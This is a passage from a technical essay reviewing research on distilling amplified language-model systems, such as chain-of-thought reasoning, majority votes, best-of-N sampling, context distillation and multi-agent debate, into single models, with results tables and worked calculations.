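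In *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (2023), Hsieh and colleagues trained a student model on answers and explanations written by PaLM, a large language model. The student learned to produce either one on request, so it can answer without spending computation on an explanation. On ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another, a student 45 times smaller than PaLM beat it after training on half of the available unlabelled examples. However, the student had trained on the task, while PaLM had seen only a few worked examples in its prompt. The study also doesn't show that explanations help with long calculations, since judging whether a statement follows takes far fewer steps than multiplying nine-digit numbers.

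Subanswers are especially relevant to amplified systems, which already produce them when working through a tree of subquestions. In the salt and sugar example, the trainer discarded the two solubility figures but could have kept each as a separate training pair. The student in the 2018 iterated amplification experiments learned this way, practising squares and cubes of a permutation alongside the higher powers that depend on them.

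*Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to do this. The task combines k functions in sequence, and the learner receives only approximate averages over the training examples, which is a reasonable model of gradient descent. If the learner trains only on the full task, either its computing time or the number of examples it needs grows exponentially with k. Adding easier versions of the task to the training data makes the full task learnable.

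The same approach works for multiplication. Deng and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-2 Small learned to multiply numbers of up to 14 digits without writing out the steps, because its training data mixed shorter problems with longer ones. That is three digits more than the length at which stepwise internalisation failed, although the study's method was designed specifically for arithmetic. They also cite a 2-billion-parameter model that reached 90% on five-digit numbers after training on 50 million examples of mixed difficulty.

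Stepwise internalisation doesn't need easier questions, but it takes a lot of training. Removing 246 symbols at eight per pass takes 31 passes through 808,000 problems, or about 25 million training examples. That much training is probably worthwhile if the student will answer billions of questions, but not if it will answer only a few thousand.

### Combining facts learned separately

A student that has learned every subanswer may still be unable to combine them. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested this with invented facts, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. A two-hop question asks where Russ's spouse was born, so the model must find who Russ is married to before it can look up where Hay was born.

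They trained four language models, including GPT-4o, on 693 such pairs of facts. For 450 pairs, the training data also included the two-hop question, answered both directly and with the link written out. For the other 243, it included only the two separate facts. The models recalled those facts perfectly. They usually combined them when they could write Hay's name first, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

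One possible reason is that a network uses its layers in a fixed order, so it can't look up Hay's birthplace in layers that come before the ones that identify Hay. If facts were stored at random, about half of the pairs would be in the right order, so this alone would leave accuracy near 50%. The team forced one model to store the first facts in its lower layers and the second facts higher up, but accuracy did not improve.

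They then added a training signal much like the one that fixed multiplication, rewarding a middle layer for representing the spouse's name. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones. The results may differ because multiplication uses the same few digits and rules in every problem, whereas each marriage is a separate fact.

Balesni and colleagues suspect that the model learns "Hay" as something to output after a question about Russ, in a form it can't use to look up anything else. Once the model writes the name, it can use it as an input. The models did better than chance when both facts had appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. They also answered about 20% of questions correctly when only the first fact was invented and the second was something they had learned in pretraining, such as who created a programming language. They knew the second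 fact about 65% of the time. Nobody has explained why one ordinary fact helps so much.

An amplified system avoids this problem because it writes down each subanswer before asking the next question. A one-pass student trained separately on the same subanswers gets no practice at connecting them, so its training data should also include the combined questions. The 450 worked examples in this study were too few, or too unlike one another, to teach a general method.

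Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found a similar weakness when all the facts were in the prompt. The prompt gave three people's birth years and stated that three others were each born in the same year as one of them. The model then had to give the birth year of someone in the second group. Models with 8 billion parameters, pretrained on a trillion tokens, reached at most about 50% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of their advantage over guessing. Allen-Zhu recommends including simple reasoning examples early in pretraining, because such skills can be hard to teach afterwards. Balesni and colleagues had more success with facts in the prompt, but their 8-billion-parameter model had trained on about 15 times as much text and had then learned to follow instructions.

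### Progress in 2025 and 2026

Larger and newer models do much better with real facts. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt asked models questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. The models had to answer immediately, and the dataset made it hard to succeed by recalling memorized answers or guessing common ones.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
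|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

The two newer models had the benefit of filler tokens. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and 18%. Its results are also slightly uncertain, because Google offers no way to turn off its reasoning. Greenblatt used a workaround and marked any response that returned reasoning as wrong, but some reasoning may have gone unreported.

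On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance. If Gemini 3 Pro's errors were independent and equally likely at each hop, its 60% accuracy on two hops would imply 46% on three and 36% on four. Its accuracy fell much faster than that. The model may have too few layers to do that many look-ups in sequence, but long combinations of facts are also rarer in training data. The models did better at recalling several numbers and adding them, a task in which the look-ups can happen in parallel.

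Later models have improved further. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on all the selected multi-hop questions, while GPT-6 Astra did well on some and moderately on others. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers a wider range of tasks, using 43 benchmarks and 14 models released between 2019 and 2026. Without a chain of thought, the best models, such as GPT-5.5, are right half the time on questions that take people about three minutes. This time horizon has doubled roughly every year since 2019.

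## Prompting procedures and majority votes trained into direct answers

In long multiplication and multi-hop questions, each step depends on the one before, and the student has to fit all the steps into its layers. But many ways of amplifying a language model add very few sequential steps. A program may take a vote among several answers, keep the answer with the highest score, or run two or three fixed prompts. In a vote, unlike a debate among agents, the copies of the model work independently, so they can all run at once. A student trained to imitate such a system may need hardly any more sequential steps than one copy does.

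### What a student learns from a vote

Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model gives the right one 60% of the time. If the model answers five times, the majority is right when at least three of the answers are:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

A student that always gives the model's most common answer is right every time, so it is more accurate than the vote that trained it. A vote of 25 answers would be right 85% of the time, but a very large vote would match the student.

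If the student copies the vote's probabilities, it gives the right answer 68% of the time. It can then reach 100% by always choosing its most probable answer, or the trainer can hold a new vote among copies of the student and train on that. The table shows the results of several rounds of voting and training if each student copies the vote exactly.

| Round | Right answer is most common | Wrong answer is most common |
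|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 68% | 32% |
| 2 | 81% | 19% |
| 3 | 95% | 5% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The same training raises accuracy on the first question to 100% and lowers it on the second to 0%. If 70 of 100 questions are like the first and 30 are like the second, a single answer is right 54% of the time, a vote of five 57%, and the final student 70%. With the proportions reversed, the figures are 46%, 43% and 30%.

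### Four prompting procedures

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, used one model, Llama-2-70B-chat, as both teacher and student. "System 2" is a psychological term for slow, deliberate thinking, and they apply it to any procedure that writes intermediate text before answering. They ran four procedures on questions without using correct answers, discarded the intermediate text and trained the model on the final outputs:

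- Rephrase and Respond restates the question in more detail and then answers the new version.
- System 2 Attention, which *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)* (2023) introduced, rewrites the prompt without irrelevant or misleading material and answers from what remains.
- Branch-Solve-Merge judges which of two chatbot replies is better. It lists criteria, scores the replies on each one and averages the scores.
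- Chain of thought solves a problem in written steps.

The team chose training targets based on agreement among the model's outputs. For Rephrase and Respond, they sampled eight answers and kept the majority answer. For System 2 Attention, the model read 20 of its own answers and wrote the one most consistent with them. They ran Branch-Solve-Merge on each pair of replies in both orders and dropped the pair if the winner changed. For chain of thought, they took a majority vote of ten samples.

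| Procedure and task | Direct answer | Procedure | Student | Tokens, procedure → student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase and Respond, joining the last letters of words | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% | 42 → 26 |
| Rephrase and Respond, tracking a coin through flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% | 112 → 50 |
| System 2 Attention, factual questions with a misleading hint | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% | 147 → 56 |
| Branch-Solve-Merge, agreement with human judges | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% | 2,118 → 4 |
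| Chain of thought, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% | 270 → 18 |

The student scored higher than the procedure on three tasks and kept 93% of the procedure's gain on the coin task. These comparisons somewhat favor the students, because the procedures' scores appear to come from single runs, while the students trained on votes or filtered outputs. Their actual teachers were therefore stronger than the table's scores indicate.

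On the letter task, Yu and colleagues trained a student on the model's own direct answers, using the same vote but no rephrasing, and it reached 69.5%. More than half of the improvement from 30% to 98% therefore didn't need the procedure. A student trained on the full procedure's answers without the vote reached 87.5%. Training took only three updates, so the model could probably do the task already and mainly had to learn how to interpret the question.

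Something similar may be true of the coin task. Adding hints such as "Flip means reverse" to the question raised the untrained model's score to 66.8%, an increase about half as large as the one from rephrasing.

The judging result is the most useful in practice because the student used four tokens where the procedure used more than 2,000. When the two replies swapped places, the student changed its verdict in 12% of cases, compared with 30% for the procedure and 57% for the untrained model. The filter had selected for this consistency. On a different set of conversations, the student agreed with people 72% of the time and the procedure 65%, so the student had not just adapted to the training data. Students trained on the verdict alone did better in seven of eight categories than students trained to write out the evaluation as well.

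### Why mathematics was different

On school mathematics, the student lost the entire gain from written reasoning. Wrong training targets do not fully explain this, since 57% of them were right and the student solved only 7% of the test problems. The student also had 5,000 updates, which was not much less training than the others got. The vote, though, removed only 12 of the 7,473 training questions.

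Yu and colleagues say only that these problems need a very different kind of reasoning. The difference may be in what the intermediate text does. In the successful cases, it mostly changes how the model reads the question or what it looks for, and the same change works for the whole task. In a mathematics problem, the text contains values that the answer depends on. If a shop sells 14 boxes of 12 pencils and then 30 loose pencils, the model needs to calculate 168 before it can add 30, and the next problem will need different values in a different order.

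The coin task doesn't fit this distinction perfectly, because the model has to keep track of each flip. But the sequences were probably short, and the student still wrote 50 tokens per question, which left room for some intermediate steps.

Too little data and the lack of intermediate targets are likelier causes of the failure than too little serial depth, though Yu and colleagues did not test them separately. The model has 80 layers, far more than the number of steps in these problems, so the failure doesn't show that a direct answer is impossible. In other models, gradually removing the written steps had preserved part of the gain on the same kind of problem, but with about 50 times as many training problems.

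### Best-of-N sampling

A vote works only if answers are short enough to compare. For a summary or an essay, a program can draw N answers, score each with a reward model (a network trained to predict which answers people prefer) and return the one with the highest score. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that this is close to the best possible way to beat the original model's answers using only sampling and scoring. But it takes N times the computation, and the user has to wait until every answer is complete. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) therefore distils the method for live voice conversations instead of running it during them.

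Let F(y) be the chance that one answer from the base model scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the chance that it scores strictly lower. If no two different answers have the same score, best-of-N returns y with probability

t(y) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N

Suppose the base model gives a poor answer half the time, a fair one 30% of the time and a good one 20% of the time. With N = 4, the probabilities become 6%, 35% and 59%.

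Researchers measure how far this moves the model using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If b(y) is the base model's probability for y, the divergence is

KL(t‖b) = Σ t(y) log(t(y)/b(y))

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that log N − (N − 1)/N, which many papers give as the value of this divergence, is only an upper bound. In the example, the bound is 0.64 and the true value is 0.56. The difference can be much larger. If the base model has only two equally likely answers, the divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69, but the formula gives 3.6 for N = 100. The formula is accurate when each answer is improbable, as is usual with long texts.

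The bound grows slowly, reaching only 3.2 at N = 64. A small divergence is desirable because it suggests the model has kept its other abilities. Beirami and colleagues also show that best-of-N beats a fresh answer from the base model at most N/(N + 1) of the time, because each of the N + 1 answers is equally likely to be the best, and N of them belong to the best-of-N system. The limit is 80% for N = 4 and 98% for N = 64.

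### Training a model to match the best of N

The simplest way to distil best-of-N is to train on the winning answers. In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) found that this gave a poor balance between high reward and low divergence from the base model.

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, combine two kinds of training. If s is the student's distribution, they minimise

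(1 − β) · KL(t‖s) + β · KL(s‖t)

The first term amounts to training on the answers best-of-N selects. It makes the student cover every answer best-of-N might return, which can spread its probabilities too widely. The second term scores the student's own answers, which can make the student collapse onto a few good ones. In a summarisation test with N = 8, setting β to 0.5 lowered both divergences and produced higher-ranked answers than training on the selected answers alone.

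Sessa and colleagues also distil in rounds, which they connect to iterated amplification. If two answers are each already the best of two, the better one is the best of four, so ten perfect rounds would match best-of-1,024 while drawing only two candidates at a time. In their tests, the reward levelled off when they distilled a fixed best-of-N system but kept rising over repeated rounds. A higher reward doesn't always mean better answers, because as N grows, selection eventually favours answers that the reward model overrates. Google used a version of the method to train its Gemma 1.1 models.

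It is less clear how much of best-of-N's gain a single sample recovers. Sessa and colleagues plot rewards over time but don't report the share recovered. Amini and colleagues trained models to write positive film reviews and compared their trade-offs between reward and divergence. Their method produced half of the best trade-offs among the trained models, but best-of-N still did better.

On robot control tasks, *Generative Value Classifier* (2026) compares best-of-N with a policy that produces an action in one step. On one task, both reached a 96% success rate, although the one-step policy learned more slowly. On a second, best-of-N succeeded 91% of the time and no setting of the one-step policy worked. On a third, the one-step policy peaked at about 30% and then got worse, while best-of-N reached 40%. The one-step policy learned from estimates of each action's value, not from best-of-N's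 choices, so the comparison is only indirect.

*FASTER* (2026) trained a policy on the chosen actions, but the policy performed much worse than a method that filters candidates before computing them fully. The paper attributes this to a training target that kept changing with the value estimates. AlphaGo Zero's network also learned from a changing target, so a changing target doesn't always prevent this kind of training from working.

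### Students that pass the vote

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used majority votes to set the rewards for reinforcement learning. The model writes 64 solutions to a question, and the program treats the most common final answer as correct. It then gives each of 32 solutions a reward of 1 if it matches that answer and 0 if it doesn't, and training makes the rewarded solutions more likely. The next vote uses the updated model. Nobody supplies correct answers, but the model trains on the test questions.

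The table gives the average accuracy of single samples before and after training. AMC is an easier mathematics competition than AIME.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, without its reasoning mode | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

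Single samples from the trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B were also more accurate than a vote of 64 by the original model, on every benchmark in that comparison. After training, a smaller model's average on AMC was more than 20 points above the score from a vote of 16 before training. A vote of 64 usually picks the same answer as a much larger vote, so the students can't have improved only by learning to give the original model's most common answer. On some questions, the most common answer must have changed from wrong to right, presumably because of what the model learned from other questions.

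Some of the learning may have been quite basic. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 26% of the easiest problems in MATH-500 and 22% of the hardest, so difficulty was evidently not its main obstacle. After separate training on each level, it solved 71% of the easiest and 39% of the hardest. Its solutions to the easiest problems shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624, with a limit of 3,072. Much of the gain probably came from learning to finish and state an answer, which would also help on new questions. Training on one benchmark did improve the 7-billion-parameter model's scores on the others.

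Zuo and colleagues attribute the method's tolerance of wrong votes to a "lucky hit". At the start of training on AIME, the vote chose the right answer for only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. Suppose the right answer is 7 and ten solutions give 3, 3, 5, 9, 2, 4, 8, 6, 1 and 7. The vote picks 3, but seven of the nine wrong solutions still correctly get no reward. This helps explain why a wrong vote may do limited harm, but it explains the improvement less well, because the vote still rewards a wrong answer and gives the right one nothing.

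*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes cases where a popular wrong answer gains votes from round to round, like the second question in the invented example. It proposes checking answers with external tools before the vote. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead tracks measures such as how often the winning answer changes to detect when the vote on a question has become unreliable. In *Learning on the Job* (2025), Qwen3-8B did best on mathematics when it first trained on related problems from a larger collection and then on its own votes.

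The trained models still write out full solutions, so training has replaced many calls with one without removing the serial work within that call.

### Self-improvement as sharpening

A model can improve by training on its own answers, even though it receives no new information. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) explains this as a computational gain. A model can easily calculate how probable a given answer is, but finding the most probable answer is hard.

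Suppose an answer begins with the word A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. A has three equally likely continuations, and B has only one. The most probable complete answer begins with B and has probability 0.4, while each answer beginning with A has probability 0.2. A model that picks the most likely word at every step starts with A, so it doesn't produce the most probable answer.

Sharpening means training a model to favour the answers it already rates highest. In the version Huang and colleagues analyse, the rating is the answer's log-probability under the base model, log b(y|x), and y* is the answer with the highest rating. A student counts as sharpened if it gives y* with probability at least 1 − δ on all but a fraction ε of questions. In practice, raising that probability above one half is enough, because each word of y* is then the most likely word at its step.

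The cost depends on how often the base model produces y* by chance:

C = average over questions of 1 / b(y*|x)

If the probability is 1/20 on every question, C is 20. If it is 1/2 on half the questions and 1/1,000 on the rest, C is 501, because rare answers dominate the average.

Training on best-of-N winners succeeds with a total number of samples of the order of

C · log|Π| · log(1/δ) / (δε²)

where |Π| is the number of different models that training could produce. Huang and colleagues also prove a lower bound for any method that only samples from the base model and evaluates the samples' probabilities. In the worst case, it needs at least of the order of

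C · log|Π| / (ε² · (1 + log(C/ε)))

For a fixed δ, the two bounds nearly agree, so halving the share of failures takes roughly four times as many samples. Choosing N separately for each question can reduce the increase to about twice as many. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can remove the dependence on C, but only if the models have a suitable mathematical structure.

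The theory assumes that the student can represent the best-of-N distribution. Huang and colleagues note that representing that distribution differs from compressing a chain of thought, because best-of-N runs in parallel. The theory doesn't guarantee that the most probable answer is correct.

Each model generated 50 answers per question and was trained on the most probable one. Compared with the base model's word-by-word choices, this raised the accuracy of Phi-3.5-Mini by 19% on competition mathematics, 12% on logic puzzles and 2% on school mathematics. Mistral-7B gained 9% on competition mathematics, with a wide margin of error. These results are for the best version from each training run, which makes the gains look slightly larger. Generating more answers sometimes lowered accuracy, because some models' most probable answers were short ones that skipped the reasoning.

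### The loss of variety

*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that a majority vote discards every minority answer, which on hard questions often includes the right one. This matters most to users who can check answers, for example by running a program against tests. If a model is right 40% of the time, at least one of five samples is right 92% of the time. After four rounds of training on votes, that chance would fall to about 0.5%.

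Sampled answers often have a lot of variety that could be lost. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, 50 samples almost always included a correct answer, though this is less impressive on the tasks with only two or four options.

Zuo and colleagues found that during training on AMC, the accuracy of a majority vote over 16 samples rose along with that of single samples, so training had not used up the benefit of voting. But a more accurate vote doesn't show that the model still produces rare correct answers. *TTRV* (2025) rewards each answer by its frequency, instead of rewarding only the most common one, and adds a term based on how spread out the answers are. It reports better results than plain majority voting on tasks with images.

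Another option is to keep using best-of-N and train the model to generate good candidates for it. According to *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026), such a model learns to mix its best answers with more varied ones, and the mix shifts towards variety as N grows. Keeping best-of-N gives up the speed that distillation was meant to provide.

Iterated training stops helping once the copies all agree, which is the kind of fixed point Christiano described. In the invented example, a fifth round would add almost nothing to the fourth, whether the model has settled on the right answer or the wrong one. Further progress would need new questions or another form of amplification.

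### Long prompts trained into the weights

A company may put 5,000 tokens of instructions in front of every request. Context distillation trains a model to behave as if it had been given those instructions. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) describes it as self-distillation in which only the teacher receives the prompt.

*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) has the student write an answer y to a question x without the instructions c. The teacher, which can see c, then gives its probabilities for every next token. Training minimises

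Σᵢ KL(s(·|x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) ‖ t(·|c, x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁))

where s and t are the student's and teacher's next-token probabilities. This is a much richer target than the single answer that a vote returns. Because the student trains on its own text, it also gets corrections in the situations that its own mistakes lead to.

Removing a prompt also places only modest serial demands on the student, since it saves reading and memory but doesn't remove a long chain of written steps. The student may still have trouble combining facts from a distilled document, as models did with the separately trained facts about Russ and Hay.

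The main drawback is that each new prompt needs its own training run, which *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) calls too slow for interactive use. Its method trains a single mapping that replaces the separate runs. Doc-to-LoRA also internalises new documents without a separate training run for each, and it works on documents longer than those it was trained on. In one test, it transferred information from a model that can process images to a text-only model, which could then classify images.

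## Teams of agents distilled into one reasoning model

Votes and fixed prompts add few sequential steps. A team of agents does long sequential work as well as parallel work, because each model reads and responds to what the others have written. A student that imitates the team makes only one call, but in that call it can write a chain of thought with as many steps as the team's whole conversation. If the student falls short, a lack of sequential steps is therefore unlikely to be the reason, and limits in its capacity, data or supervision are more likely.

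### A debate that produces training data

*AgentArk* (Luo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a debate among five copies of one model as the teacher. Each copy first answers the question separately. In each later round, every copy reads the other four copies' reasoning from the previous round and may revise its own. The debate ends when the copies agree or after three rounds, and another agent then summarises the final answer.

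Another model then checks the answers against the known correct ones, and the researchers keep only reasoning that led to a correct answer. They favour reasoning in which an agent made a mistake, read a criticism and corrected itself. The known answers make this easier than iterated amplification, where the student has only the amplified system's answers to learn from.

Luo and colleagues tried three ways of training a student on the debates:

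- Reasoning-enhanced fine-tuning trains the student to write an agent's reasoning and then the answer.
- Data augmentation gives the student up to three correct solutions to each question, chosen because they take different routes.
- Process-aware distillation uses a process reward model, a network that scores each step of a solution and not only its answer.

The process reward model learns to score steps that fit the debate's consensus above other steps. The student then writes several solutions to each question. If solution i has a score of Rᵢ, and the group has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the solution's advantage is

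Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

Scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 give advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training makes the solutions with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. It also penalizes the model for moving too far from the original model.

According to Luo and colleagues, early attempts to distill teams trained students on the team's final outputs or on simplified records of its conversation. Later methods used more of the interaction, for instance by representing it as a graph or deriving preferences between answers from a debate. Many of them relied on roles or rewards designed for a particular task.

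### What the students gained

Luo and colleagues report that distillation improved single models by 4.8% on average and left them only slightly worse than the debating team. The gains varied widely between students. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, for students trained on debates among copies of Qwen3-32B about the same kind of problem. The third column is for students trained on the dataset's correct answers instead of the debates.

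| Student | Before training | Answers only | Reasoning-enhanced | Data augmentation | Process-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 88.2% | 81.4% | 86.7% | 87.1% | 89.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.3% | 63.6% | 75.8% | 77.8% | 76.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 51.1% | 56.6% | 63.2% | 66.3% | 63.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69.1% | 59.6% | 69.7% | 70.8% | 70.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 41.9% | 37.9% | 39.0% | 48.7% | 42.8% |

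Process-aware distillation was the only method that improved all five students, but four of its gains were under two points. The smallest student stayed below 50%. An 8-billion-parameter model scores 88% without this training, so the smallest student almost certainly fell well short of a debate among 32-billion-parameter models. Training on answers alone made four of the five students worse.

On medical exam questions, by contrast, training on answers alone worked about as well as the best debate method for the two 8-billion-parameter students, and 4.5 to 6.3 points better for the other three. These questions mostly test knowledge, so intermediate steps may be of little use as a training target.

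In one of Luo and colleagues' examples, Cindy has 5 green eggs, twice as many blue ones, one fewer pink than blue, and a third as many yellow as pink. The untrained model correctly added these up to 27, then wrote that the answer was 24 and kept rechecking in circles. All five agents in the debate reached 27, and so did the student. The agents had no errors to correct here, so the student may mainly have learned to stop once it had the answer.

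Going from 5 agents to 10 or 20 modestly improved Qwen3-8B but not Qwen3-0.6B, which sometimes got worse. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the small model's limited capacity. Replacing a 0.6-billion-parameter process reward model with an 8-billion-parameter one left the small student's average on GSM8K unchanged at 42.6%, so their figures don't support their conclusion that a large process reward model matters more than a large student.

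The costs differ much more than the accuracies:

| System | Training, in H100 GPU-hours | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| Undistilled model | 0 | 1 |
| Five-agent debate | 0 | Up to 16 |
| Student, reasoning-enhanced | About 6 | 1 |
| Student, data augmentation | About 8 | 1 |
| Student, process-aware | About 160 | 1 |

The training figures are for a student with 8 billion parameters and exclude the debates, which all three methods need. GSM8K has 7,473 training questions, so generating debates for all of them takes up to about 120,000 model calls. Luo and colleagues describe the student as reasoning in a single forward pass, but it writes out its steps, which takes many passes.

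### Teams and single agents at equal cost

A team that beats a single call may do so only because it uses more computation. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, calculated how many independent samples would use as many tokens as one debate. If K agents debate for T rounds and each reads its peers' latest messages, the number is

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

where r is the share of a sample's tokens that the model writes itself. With a 100-token question and 300-token answers, r is 0.75, and three rounds among five agents cost as much as 45 samples. This formula counts reading and writing equally, which is somewhat unfair to teams. In a pilot for *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), even a single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote, so matching total tokens would mostly charge a team for reading the same prompts again.

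An experiment by Choi and colleagues, reanalysed by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, separates the effect of drawing more samples from the effect of debate. Across 14 combinations of model and benchmark, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time. A vote among five agents' opening answers, given before they had read each other's, was right 74.7% of the time, but after the agents debated, accuracy was only 71.5%. The extra samples added 7.6 points, and the debate then removed 3.1. Across nine published studies, teams scored an average of 4.2 points lower than single models that drew several samples or had a matched budget.

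A simple model shows how discussion can lower accuracy. Suppose that in each round an agent with a wrong answer switches to the right one with probability a, and an agent with the right answer switches to a wrong one with probability b. If p is the agents' accuracy, one round changes it by

(1 − p)a − pb

so accuracy moves towards a / (a + b). With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, this is 67%. Agents that start at 50% gain from the discussion, and agents that start at 80% lose. Real agents probably pay attention to how many of their peers disagree with them, which this model ignores.

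*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares single agents with five team designs on two sets of multi-hop questions. Each team had the same limit on thinking tokens, the reasoning tokens that come before an answer, as a single agent. The table averages accuracy over both sets and four models. In the sequential team, a planner divides the question into steps for agents that work one after another. In the ensemble, agents answer separately and a judge picks one answer.

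| Thinking-token limit | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

The single agent scored higher from 500 tokens upwards, though at 10,000 tokens the best team design trailed it by only 0.3 points. At 100 tokens, neither approach produced useful reasoning. Debate did better than the single agent in some cases, such as with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder question set.

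The single agent and the sequential team each answered some questions correctly that the other missed, so equal accuracy would not have meant that they gave the same answers. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1,000 tokens, both were right on 265 questions, only the single agent on 124, and only the team on 72. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other named things as the single agent, which sometimes led it to the answer and sometimes distracted it from the question.

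Tran and Kiela also argue from information theory that a single agent should have the advantage. Let Y be the right answer, C everything the single agent can read, and M the messages that a team passes on. Since the team derives M from C,

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The inequality is correct, but it compares ideal readers. A proof contains no information that its axioms lack, yet most people need the proof. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi likewise notes, about a similar theorem, that a real model can benefit from extra computation on material it has already read, and communication is one way to spend that computation.

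When Tran and Kiela replaced 30% of the tokens in the context with random ones, the single agent still did better than the sequential team. At 70%, the team was clearly better, perhaps because splitting the work helped it filter out misleading text.

Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, counted calls instead of tokens. They searched for better prompts for one 7-billion-parameter model without changing its weights. The search used the same number of calls for a single agent as for a team made up of a planner, an executor and a critic. On 134 household tasks in a text-based simulation, the team succeeded 76.9% of the time and the single agent 75.4%, a difference of two tasks. After the search, the team used 32 calls per task and the single agent used 18. On a shopping task the team did worse, though not significantly.

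The search left the planner's and critic's prompts empty, and the critic never changed the executor's decision. A stronger model might make better use of the roles. There were also too few tasks to rule out a real advantage of several points.

These studies make it harder to interpret the gains from distilling a team. If much of the team's advantage comes from extra computation, a student can recover that much by writing a longer chain of reasoning, whether or not it has learned anything from the debate. The most useful control would train the same student on an equal number of filtered solutions that a single model wrote without debate. Luo and colleagues ran a similar control by distilling independent samples into Qwen3-8B. This raised the GSM8K score by about 0.4 points, compared with 0.9 for the best debate method, and a difference that small could easily be chance on a test of 1,319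 questions.

### Writing a tree as one chain

A single model can do the work of a tree of calls by writing each subquestion, its working and its answer in turn, then combining the answers. This doesn't strictly require training. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) describes converting each agent's role into a skill with a description and a set of instructions. The single model then chooses which skill to use, instead of the team choosing which agent acts next.

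The chain is slower than a tree whose branches run in parallel. With the earlier four-level tree of 40 calls, the user waits for about 800 tokens. If one chain does the same work, the user waits for 8,000 tokens, ten times as long.

Attention also takes more computation in a longer text, since a text of n tokens needs about n²/2 comparisons between tokens. The chain needs 32 million comparisons, while 40 separate calls of 200 tokens need only 800,000, ignoring the questions and subanswers that the calls must read. The rest of the network's computation depends only on the number of tokens, so the total rises by much less than a factor of 40.

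The chain also lacks the fresh context that each call in a tree starts with. Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, measured the effect in agents that search the web, run code and read files. Their single 8-billion-parameter agent reread its whole history at every turn and used 19,500 tokens per question when it reasoned before acting. A team of the same models that kept a short shared record used at most 11,700.

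The team was also more accurate. When only the agent directing the others used reasoning, the team solved 55% of a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 40% for the single 8-billion-parameter agent and 45% for a single 32-billion-parameter agent. On GAIA, a test of general tool use, the team and the larger agent both scored 23%. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of using a team from the effect of keeping a short record, which a single agent could also do. But it suggests that results at equal thinking tokens may not apply to long jobs with tools, where most of the text comes from outside the model.

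### Students of long reasoning traces

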